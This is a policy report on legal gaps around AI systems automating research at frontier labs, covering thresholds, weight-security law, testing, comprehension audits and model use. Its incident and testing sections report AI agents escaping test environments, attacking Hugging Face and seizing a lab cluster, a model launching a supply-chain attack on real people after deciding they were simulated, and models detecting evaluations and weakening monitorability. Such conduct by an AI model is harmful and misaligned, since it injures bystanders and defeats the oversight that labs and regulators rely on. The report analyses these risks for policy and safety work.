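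The labs reply that nobody yet knows enough to write fixed rules. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Some independent researchers share this doubt. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet they were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people worry about.

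The history of Anthropic's threshold supports both sides. The July revision addressed a real ambiguity that the company could hardly have foreseen in 2023. But in both 2026 revisions, Anthropic settled an open question by choosing the reading that was harder to meet, and the threshold would constrain Anthropic itself. Only four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, which a company intent on avoiding it would not have done. Still, the declaration placed little burden on the company, because by then its policy no longer contained an unconditional promise to pause.

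The need for flexible thresholds is also a weak argument for letting the labs judge themselves, because an outside body could revise the thresholds as the science changed. Anthropic accepts much of this and wants third parties to eventually decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough.

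## What cybersecurity rules bind frontier labs?

A lab that pauses at a threshold gains little if someone has already copied the model that crossed it. The second item on Ball's list was the lack of cybersecurity rules for labs and data centres. Europe has such rules, but the United States still largely lacks them, and the law there mostly requires labs to describe their own security.

### What a thief gets when AI can do research

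Someone who steals a model that can do AI research can use it to develop its successor, whereas a stolen chatbot becomes outdated as better ones appear. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a thief would not need to build a workforce of talented human researchers.

The paper, which grew out of a workshop with 20 participants, describes the level of ability at which this becomes most dangerous. At that level, AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. The paper calls this "little compute", but few thieves could pay for even one frontier training run. A criminal gang that stole the weights would lack the computing power for this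 research, but a government with large data centres would have it.

Theft by governments is also the hardest for labs to stop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal model weights. It expects foreign adversaries to treat a model that can fully automate AI research as a priority target.

Automated research also makes AI systems insiders. Model A needs access to code and computing power to do its job, and it may need access to other models' weights. Clymer and colleagues worry that agents might use chips meant for experiments to do unauthorised research, or copy their own software out of the lab and keep improving it elsewhere. They recommend that labs defend against theft by AI systems as well as by people, and be able to detect any serious misuse of computing power by their agents.

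Research ideas are valuable too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival who stole a year's worth of such methods could therefore get the same result with roughly a third of the chips. Ideas are also harder to protect than weights, which are large files on a known set of servers, because a person can reveal an idea in conversation. Anthropic's planned logs of its development work would also gather many of the lab's research secrets in one place.

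### RAND's five levels

The security levels that the labs' frameworks cite come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines each level by the attackers that a system can probably keep out. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it involves |
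|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
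| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

The hardware limit at level 4 works by making model weights slow to copy. If a model takes up one terabyte and the connection out of the secure area carries one megabyte a second, copying the whole model takes more than 11 days, even for someone who has defeated every other control. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive. The limit does not protect research ideas, which can be sent out with hardly any bandwidth.

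They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which is hard to reconcile with a lab where agents already work more hours than the researchers. RAND's partial solution is to let users run a model through a narrow interface that prevents copying. The same approach could work for agents, since A does not need to read its own weights to rewrite B's training code.

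RAND's levels measure only protection against theft, not against attacks on a model's integrity, so a lab could reach level 5 and still have no defence against A inserting a flaw into B. RAND also said that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 it said that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The more formal *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of requirements for that level in 2026, but no law requires labs to follow it.

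Labs generally do not publish which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few were starting on parts of level 4. If that is still roughly right, they fall short of the level 4 that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at its research threshold.

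### American state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, one of which is security. The developer must describe how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This covers a model that the lab never releases, and "modification" includes some of the tampering that RAND left out. The clause does not mention source code, research ideas or computing power, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as an "internal party".

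As with the other topics, the Act sets no minimum, so a lab that promised only level 1 and delivered it would comply. The lab may also redact details from the published framework to protect its cybersecurity. That is sensible, since a full description would help attackers, but outsiders may then be unable to tell how strong the promise is.

New York's amended RAISE Act repeats California's clause almost word for word, though the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" cybersecurity, while California's law says "approaches". From January 2027, a lab will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts.

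New York is still the more likely of the two states to go further. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the Act, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its rules for banks and insurers set specific requirements of a kind RAISE lacks, including multifactor authentication and regular penetration testing. A bill introduced in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), would require the department's new office to set minimum standards for labs' frameworks. If it passed, New York could require labs to achieve a certain level of security instead of only describing their security measures.

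Neither state's law necessarily requires a lab to report the theft of its weights. Both count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it to build better ones, but nobody is hurt, the lab has no duty under this category to tell the state. If someone later uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people, the duty begins when the lab discovers the attack. That could be long after the theft, when the thief may already have built models several generations more advanced.

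In the whistleblower provisions of California's law, the definition of a critical safety incident also includes theft of model weights that results in property damage or loss. An employee responsible for managing the risk of such a theft can therefore be legally protected when raising concerns about it, even though the lab might not have to report the theft.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act is more demanding because it requires protection, not just a description of it. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which includes the data centre. The Act does not define "adequate".

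The Code of Practice narrows the meaning by requiring each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches RAND's level 3. The signatory must also plan for any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. A lab whose models can do AI research would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from foreign governments, but the Code does not name level 4 or 5.

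The Code also treats AI systems as possible insider threats. Its security measures, which include isolating models in sandboxes and checking training data for tampering, are meant to protect against models that copy themselves out of the lab or sabotage the lab's work. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it, whether or not anyone is injured.

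Article 55 binds a lab whether or not it signs the Code. The main gap, which also affects the Act's other requirements, is that on the narrow reading of the Act, the cybersecurity requirement does not cover a model that the lab uses only internally.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Its aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, but nearly all its instructions are to federal agencies. The agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the defences of government computers and to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry, for finding and fixing software flaws.

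The order's section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

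Besides being voluntary, this framework has two weaknesses when applied to automated research. It selects models by their hacking ability, so it might miss a model that is much better at AI research than at hacking. Early access also depends on a planned release, so it would not happen if a lab kept A to itself.

The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter some thieves, but the laws the order cites punish intruders and do not require a lab to secure its systems.

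### General law

Several older rules apply to labs because they handle personal data, sell shares or run large computer systems. European data protection law requires companies to secure personal data, but this requirement does not cover model weights as such. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. Its definition of a data-centre service excludes facilities that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so it could cover a company that hosts a lab's computers but not a lab that owns and runs its own data centre.

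Rules adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a listed lab's best model would almost certainly be material. This duty may guarantee disclosure better than SB 53 does, but it only requires the company to tell shareholders after a breach and sets no minimum standard for security.

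| Rule | Does it demand a level of protection? | Must a lab report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, but the lab must keep its own promises | Not under the category for weights |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, but the lab must keep its own promises | Not under the category for weights |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes: "adequate", which the Code makes roughly level 3 or higher | Yes, within five days under the Code |
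| June 2026 executive order | No | No |
| US securities rules | No | Yes, if the lab is listed and the theft is material |

Ball's claim was too broad when he made it in February 2026. Article 55 already applied, although the Commission could not enforce it until August. His claim was right in substance about American law, and it still is. An American lab that uses a model to do most of its research can legally protect that model with whatever security the lab has chosen to promise.

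### When AI agents left their test environments

The best-known security failures of 2026 came from inside the labs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. According to IFP, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, later reported similar but less complex incidents.

The takeover of the cluster has received less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is closer to what Clymer and colleagues warned about a year earlier. An agent that controls a lab's computing power could in principle use it for unapproved research. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents tried to do this.

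| Incident | Who was affected | What officials learned and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI's own cluster, Hugging Face and other outside services | A California official discussed it at a hearing on August 10, and the state opened an investigation that month. OpenAI also gave the EU's AI Office documents voluntarily |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Three outside organisations | Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily |
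| UK AI Security Institute, reported after OpenAI's | IFP does not identify anyone outside the institute | The institute is itself part of the British government |

Of the three American state reporting duties, only California's was in force. It probably did not apply to OpenAI's incident, and it would have covered the other two incidents only if they met its high threshold. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because its law defines an incident the same way. No federal law fills this gap, and IFP recommends that Congress legislate on incident reporting.

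Even when California's SB 53 requires a lab to report an incident, the lab reports to the state rather than the victim, so the law would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of reported incidents, but it need not include events below the reporting threshold.

The British incident shows another limit of SB 53. The law puts the reporting duty on the company that trained the model, so a government tester doesn't have to report, although any member of the public may send California a report. Giving a model to an outside evaluator also does not count as deploying it, so a model can be running on another organisation's computers before its developer has to publish anything about it.

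In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it might have applied to both companies. That depends on whether the Act covers a model that is being tested, which is also at issue in the investigations the Commission is preparing.

### Guidelines for protecting weights, and what they would cost

RAND argues for a common standard because each lab now decides for itself which attackers to prepare for. That is reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but the theft of a model that can build better models would harm many people who had no say in the decision.

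IFP proposes that American defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND agree on guidelines for reaching security level 4 or 5. They would also build a secure cluster for government use. Labs could transfer their most sensitive weights there in an emergency, and dangerous tests could be run there with less risk of a model escaping. IFP cites RAND's estimates that a small trial facility would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will make weaker attackers more capable.

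Such a facility would suit running a finished model better than automated research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that engineers could start building with proven technology, but the design relies on fixed software and limited connections. Those restrictions are tolerable for a finished model, but in automated research A constantly rewrites the software and may need thousands of chips to test the result.

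One objection to heavy security is that it slows research. RAND found that security level 4 sacrifices significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Protecting ideas is even more intrusive. At the top levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect labs to divide staff into compartments, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel and communication. Researchers who cannot talk freely may also miss each other's mistakes, which would be bad for safety.

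Some delay to improve security may be worth it, as Anthropic decided when it held up a training run partly to secure its weights. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months, and a theft of weights could erase much of that at once. But the delay is worthwhile only if the security measures work, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether they would. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

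The other objection is that strict rules would favour incumbents. California counts a company as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. A full-scale secure facility would cost a company just above that threshold 55 to 69 percent of a year's revenue, but would cost a company with revenue of $50 billion less than 1 percent. A shared government cluster could reduce this burden, as could rules that apply only to models above a certain level of research ability. The EU's Code already exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

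Developers that publish their weights have a bigger problem, because requiring a lab to keep a model's weights secret also bans it from releasing them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. They still favour caution for models that could rapidly improve themselves to a catastrophic level, at least until society has shown it can withstand the attacks they would make possible.

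The case for a legal minimum is much stronger at level 3 than at level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab can probably reach level 3 while remaining a recognisable company, and the EU already asks for something similar for model weights. The top levels may need government help and years of construction, so a lab that starts only once its models can do all its research will probably be too late.

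## Must anyone test or understand a system that AI engineered?

The third item on Ball's list was the lack of testing or explainability requirements for AI systems that other AI systems engineered. Suppose model A has rewritten much of the program that trains model B. A law could require the lab to test what B does or explain why B gives a particular answer. It could also require the engineers who approved A's changes to show that they understand them. These requirements are separate, because B could pass every test even if nobody at the lab knew what A had changed.

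EU law requires labs to test many of the most capable models, no matter how they built them, while American law largely leaves testing up to the labs. Legal rights to an explanation mostly protect people such as job applicants. No frontier AI law appears to require anyone at a lab to understand the work that AI did on a model.

### Tests that European law requires

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous, and the provider must document the results. The article makes no exception for AI-engineered models. Ball's claim about testing was therefore too broad for Europe, although on the narrow reading of the Act, a lab need not test a model it uses only internally.

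Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must fully evaluate a model before releasing it and run lighter tests during development at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Its testers must draw out the model's full abilities and guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

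A signatory must also consider whether a model can automate AI research, but it chooses its own tests for this. Testing B may well show that B gives dangerous advice, but it is much less likely to expose a flaw that A introduced by accident and that appears only in rare circumstances. An engineer reading A's code might have noticed such a flaw.

### Tests that American labs agree to

The US government's CAISI announced its first voluntary testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

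The agreements give the government better access than one might expect from a voluntary scheme. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes tests before and after release in its notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

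But the tests focus on national security, and CAISI can only recommend changes. It cannot delay a release or require a lab to give it access to a model.

The public also learns less from the tests than it used to. In June, after reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let publication continue where possible, because open results help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, the centre had stopped publishing, lacked a permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's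 staff to report to it informally, which critics fear could lead the centre to soften its findings.

In August, the White House finalised the framework for the June order's voluntary tests of AI models' hacking powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not released the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

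Within days of the June order, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, supported it but asked the administration to take account, in any voluntary federal testing, of AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). In a second letter in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, he asked how the government could prepare for risks from AI agents doing research inside the labs (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). A House bill described by MeriTalk would make federal tests cover AI research ability, but labs could still decline to take part.

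Britain's experience shows why that choice matters. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute did test a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so the refusals were not permanent, but a regulator with a legal right of access would not have had to wait for Anthropic to agree.

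### Why passing a test proves less when a model suspects one

A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in the institute's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

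Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 tests. If the tests resemble real use, the lab can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40, the lab can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 7 percent. The rate in real use could be even higher, because the 40 may be unusually simple cases.

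This calculation goes too far in assuming that the other 960 results are worthless, because a model can notice that it is probably in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit used interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of a test affected something the model did. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The model may have behaved better because it suspected a test, or taken more risks because it thought nothing was real.

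There is already an example of the second possibility. During one of the institute's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

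Failures in tests are therefore still strong evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and the institute's researchers recommend treating them that way. Passes are weaker evidence, but a lab can partly make up for this by examining a model's real work. If A writes code for B all day, the lab has a large record of what A does outside staged tests. To read that record, the lab usually has another AI system monitor A's actions and written reasoning, which is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

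### Whom the law on explanation protects

If a test cannot show whether B is safe, it would help to know why B acts as it does. The EU AI Act has three articles on this, all for people who use or are affected by "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 13 requires the maker to give the employer enough information to interpret the system's output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the person overseeing the system understand its abilities and limits, and stop it if necessary. Article 86 lets an applicant harmed by a decision ask the employer what role the system played and the main reasons for the decision.

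These articles rarely apply to a lab's research, because the Act does not list AI research as a high-risk use. When A changes how B learns, there is no applicant to demand an explanation and no employer to read the instructions. A lab that used A to evaluate its researchers' performance would come under the high-risk rules, but those rules would protect the researchers as employees without helping anyone understand B.

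Article 53 comes closer, because it requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained the model, including its key design choices and the reasons for them, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The lab must document those reasons even if A made the choices. However, the Act does not stop A from writing the documentation, and it does not require anyone at the lab to show that they could have written it themselves.

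American bank regulators have the most developed rules on understanding models. Their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a good one, expects banks to document their models, log problems and fix them. But Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to manage their risks in general, and the guidance would not have applied to AI labs in any case. But the omission means that legislators cannot copy rules for this kind of AI from the guidance.

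Interpretability can provide some understanding of a model that the law does not require. Anthropic's audit shows that it can detect signs that a model is treating a situation as a test, even when the model's written reasoning does not mention this. It cannot yet fully explain why a frontier model produced a given answer. Training sets billions of numbers that no one chose individually, even when people write every line of the training program. A law that required a full explanation of B's behaviour would therefore ban all frontier models, including any that people built without AI's help.

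A's changes to the training program, by contrast, are ordinary code that a competent engineer can in principle read and explain. So it is reasonable to ask a lab to understand how it built B, even though nobody can fully explain B itself.

### Are people losing track of the work?

The law already requires tests or certification of people's knowledge in some industries. Nuclear reactor operators must pass examinations, and executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. Bodkin and colleagues observe that these people work with systems whose principles are well understood, which is less true of AI.

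Some evidence suggests that using AI reduces understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. This is good evidence about people learning something new in a short session, but weaker evidence about a senior researcher at a lab, who already knows the subject and may direct agents for months.

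Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in working projects. They compared pull requests (another name for merge requests) in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that do AI development. The comparison was between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, and the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, about 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

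The share of changes that a person reviewed hardly moved. It stayed around 80 percent for ordinary contributors' changes without detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more active contributors. People reviewed a much smaller share of the changes from accounts that submitted hundreds a quarter. That share fell from about half to below 30 percent, though the study did not establish how much AI those accounts used.

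The bigger change was in how closely people seemed to read the code. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 46 percent of its old level for changes without detected AI, and to 36 percent for AI-assisted ones. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700. Multiplying the two changes suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough check, since the two figures come from different sets of contributors.

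Fewer comments per line could mean that people are skimming, but it could also mean that the code is cleaner or that an AI reviewer has already caught the small mistakes. The line count also includes automatically generated files, and public projects are not the same as a frontier lab. Still, the concern raised in the study is consistent with what some lab staff have described. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, spoke of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

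### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent examiners, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they cannot, the lab has to stop relying on the work until they can. The process has six stages:

1. The auditors, who need the technical skill of an expert in the field, spend time inside the lab learning its systems and methods.
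2. They follow the lab's research, watching for important decisions and for signs of fading attention, such as a team that triples its output while its reviewers write fewer comments.
3. They choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs. A contribution is work with a single purpose, such as a change to a training method, even if hundreds of agents worked on it.
4. They study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The team has perhaps ninety minutes to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.
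5. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal. After a failure, the lab must pause the release and internal use of any system that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures bring wider suspensions.
6. A review board looks for trends across the audits and adjusts the standards.

The audit standard applies to the team collectively. For every important question about the design, the code or the research process, at least one person must know the answer thoroughly. The team needs good but less detailed knowledge of the results. Nobody has to explain the trained model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands.

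Auditors cannot examine everything, but they can use a random sample to discover whether a lab is losing track of its work in general. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of catching one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
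|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A lab in serious trouble would therefore probably find out within a few months. But random audits would probably miss a single dangerous gap in an otherwise careful lab, so the auditors also follow warning signs.

### A team that fails

The paper describes a hypothetical team of five whose program trains many versions of a model with different settings, scores each one, and automatically sends the best to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 percent of the program. A person reviewed every change, and all the usual measures of quality looked good.

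At the audit, the team lead explains the design well. The score combines accuracy, a check that older functions still work, and a safety test. An auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, and the lead replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

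Made-up numbers and a simple average show why this matters:

| Run | Accuracy | Older functions | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 82 | 88 | 74 | 81.3 |
| 3 | 84 | 86 | 60 | 76.7 |
| 4, stopped early | 95 | 88 (filled in) | 70 (filled in) | 84.3 |

Suppose a program selects the model from run 4 and sends it to other teams, even though that model had not been safety-tested. If an auditor then asked whether the program had ever sent out an untested model, nobody present would know.

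The team fails, despite its good answers about the design. The program may not send out any more models until the team has checked the past runs, corrected the scoring and shown that it understands the code. An ordinary test might have missed the mistake, because the program works correctly whenever every run finishes. The auditor found it by asking follow-up questions, so a fixed questionnaire would not be enough.

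The audit would pass a bad decision if the people who made it understood it, so a lab would still need ordinary scientific review. In a second invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test, gets a normal result and reports that one, without finding out what caused the strange one. Her reasons for discarding the first result are poor, but she passes the audit because she knows what she did and can discuss its weaknesses.

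### Cost, gaming and the limits of understanding

No lab has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two outside auditors about three months. Each audit would take about 45 hours of the auditors' time and 7 hours of the lab's, for totals of roughly 1,000 and 150 hours, not counting the lab's work to set up access. The lab could easily spare that time, but it would be much harder to find enough auditors who know enough to challenge frontier researchers and don't depend on the labs for income or access.

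The estimate also leaves out the time researchers would need to study work that they now simply approve, which is probably the largest burden of passing the audit. If A produces in a day what takes a person a week to understand, a lab that insisted on full understanding would lose much of the speed that A provides. Supporters of the audit could fairly reply that this is the purpose. But the lost speed gives every lab a reason to weaken the standard unless its competitors face the same one.

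Teams might also try to pass the audit without the understanding it is meant to test. Short notice limits cramming, and follow-up questions can expose a rehearsed answer. The paper also proposes that labs promise no one will suffer professionally for failing, so that people have less reason to bluff. A subtler problem is that researchers may learn about A's work from summaries that A wrote. If a summary omits a flaw, the researchers could give fluent and sincere answers that omit it too. Auditors who rely on AI to prepare could make the same mistake, so at least some of their questions should come from reading the code itself.

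Engineers who understand exactly what a program is supposed to do still miss bugs, and a flaw that A had deliberately hidden would be even harder to find. The audit works best against neglect, which, on present evidence, is a more common danger than sabotage.

Clymer and colleagues ask for something narrower. They want developers to understand the details that matter for safety by the time AI agents do most of a lab's research, which they define as the point where losing the agents would hurt the lab's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Those details are how the lab trains its models, what protections it builds in, and how it tests them. They also say that developers should not let AI systems assess the evidence for safety without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Limiting the requirement to safety would make it much less work to meet, but someone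 would have to decide which parts of the work matter for safety. In the invented example, one of those parts was a line of code that filled in missing scores.

A's methods may eventually become too difficult for any person to follow. A lab would then have to give up the methods, lower the standard or rely on other AI systems to check them. Some researchers already want to automate research completely and have AI do the checking, though they acknowledge that doing this safely is an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until a lab can make a strong case for safety by other means. That seems right for now, since the code that AI writes today is hard to follow mostly because there is so much of it, and a lab can deal with that by hiring more readers or slowing down.

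### Does an AI-engineered system need its own rules?

The case for treating AI-engineered and human-engineered systems alike is that people care about what a system does. A model that helps someone make a weapon is equally dangerous whether people or AI wrote its training program. People also write code that their colleagues cannot understand, and leave for other jobs without explaining it.

A separate category for models that AI helped to build would also be awkward to apply. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the company's research work, so a rule for all such models would cover nearly every frontier model. If the rule applied only above some share of AI work, labs would have a reason to record a human as the leader of each task.

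These arguments are convincing for tests of behaviour. A dangerous ability should lead to the same test whoever built the model, and the EU's approach is sensible in this respect.

They are less convincing for the way a lab does its research. When people wrote the code, at least one of them usually understood it, so the law did not have to require this. With AI-written code, that understanding can no longer be safely assumed. AI also makes it easy for a lab to use one model, A, to write B's training program, design B's tests and judge the results. If A is wrong about what counts as safe behaviour, it may repeat the error at each stage, and the tests will then miss the error in the training program. People on a team can share blind spots too, but their errors are less likely to coincide.

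A rule could address both problems without labelling any system as AI-engineered. It could require every lab to name people who can explain the safety-critical parts of a model's development, and to have someone or something other than the builder check those parts. This would be easy for a lab whose staff wrote the code, but a lab that had handed the work to A would have to involve people in it again.

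## What legal limits apply to what a lab does with the resulting systems?

Suppose model A succeeds and the lab now has a model B that is far stronger than anything on sale. Ball's list in Hyperdimensional ends with the lack of specific legal limits on what a lab may do next. The lab could keep B secret, use it to build a model C, use it in its own business, sell access to it, give it to one government, or publish its weights.

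American law allows all six by default, and no agency has to approve any of them in advance. Most of the law that applies is general law, under which someone can sue after B has done harm. The exception is export control, which the Commerce Department can impose on a named model within hours, as it did in June 2026.

| What the lab does with B | What the law requires beforehand | What can follow afterwards |
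|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret | Very little; California wants summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Negligence suits, if B escapes and causes harm |
| Uses it to build C | The same, though Commerce could restrict which staff handle the weights | A shareholder suit, if directors ignored the danger |
| Uses it in its own business | The ordinary rules of that business, such as approval for a new drug | A competition case, if the lab shuts out rivals unfairly |
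| Sells access | A transparency report in California; an export licence if Commerce demands one | Negligence, product liability and consumer protection cases |
| Gives it to one government | Usually nothing for the US government; possibly an export licence for a foreign one | Very little |
| Publishes the weights | A transparency report in California | Negligence suits that would be hard to win |

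### Labs that hold stronger models than they sell

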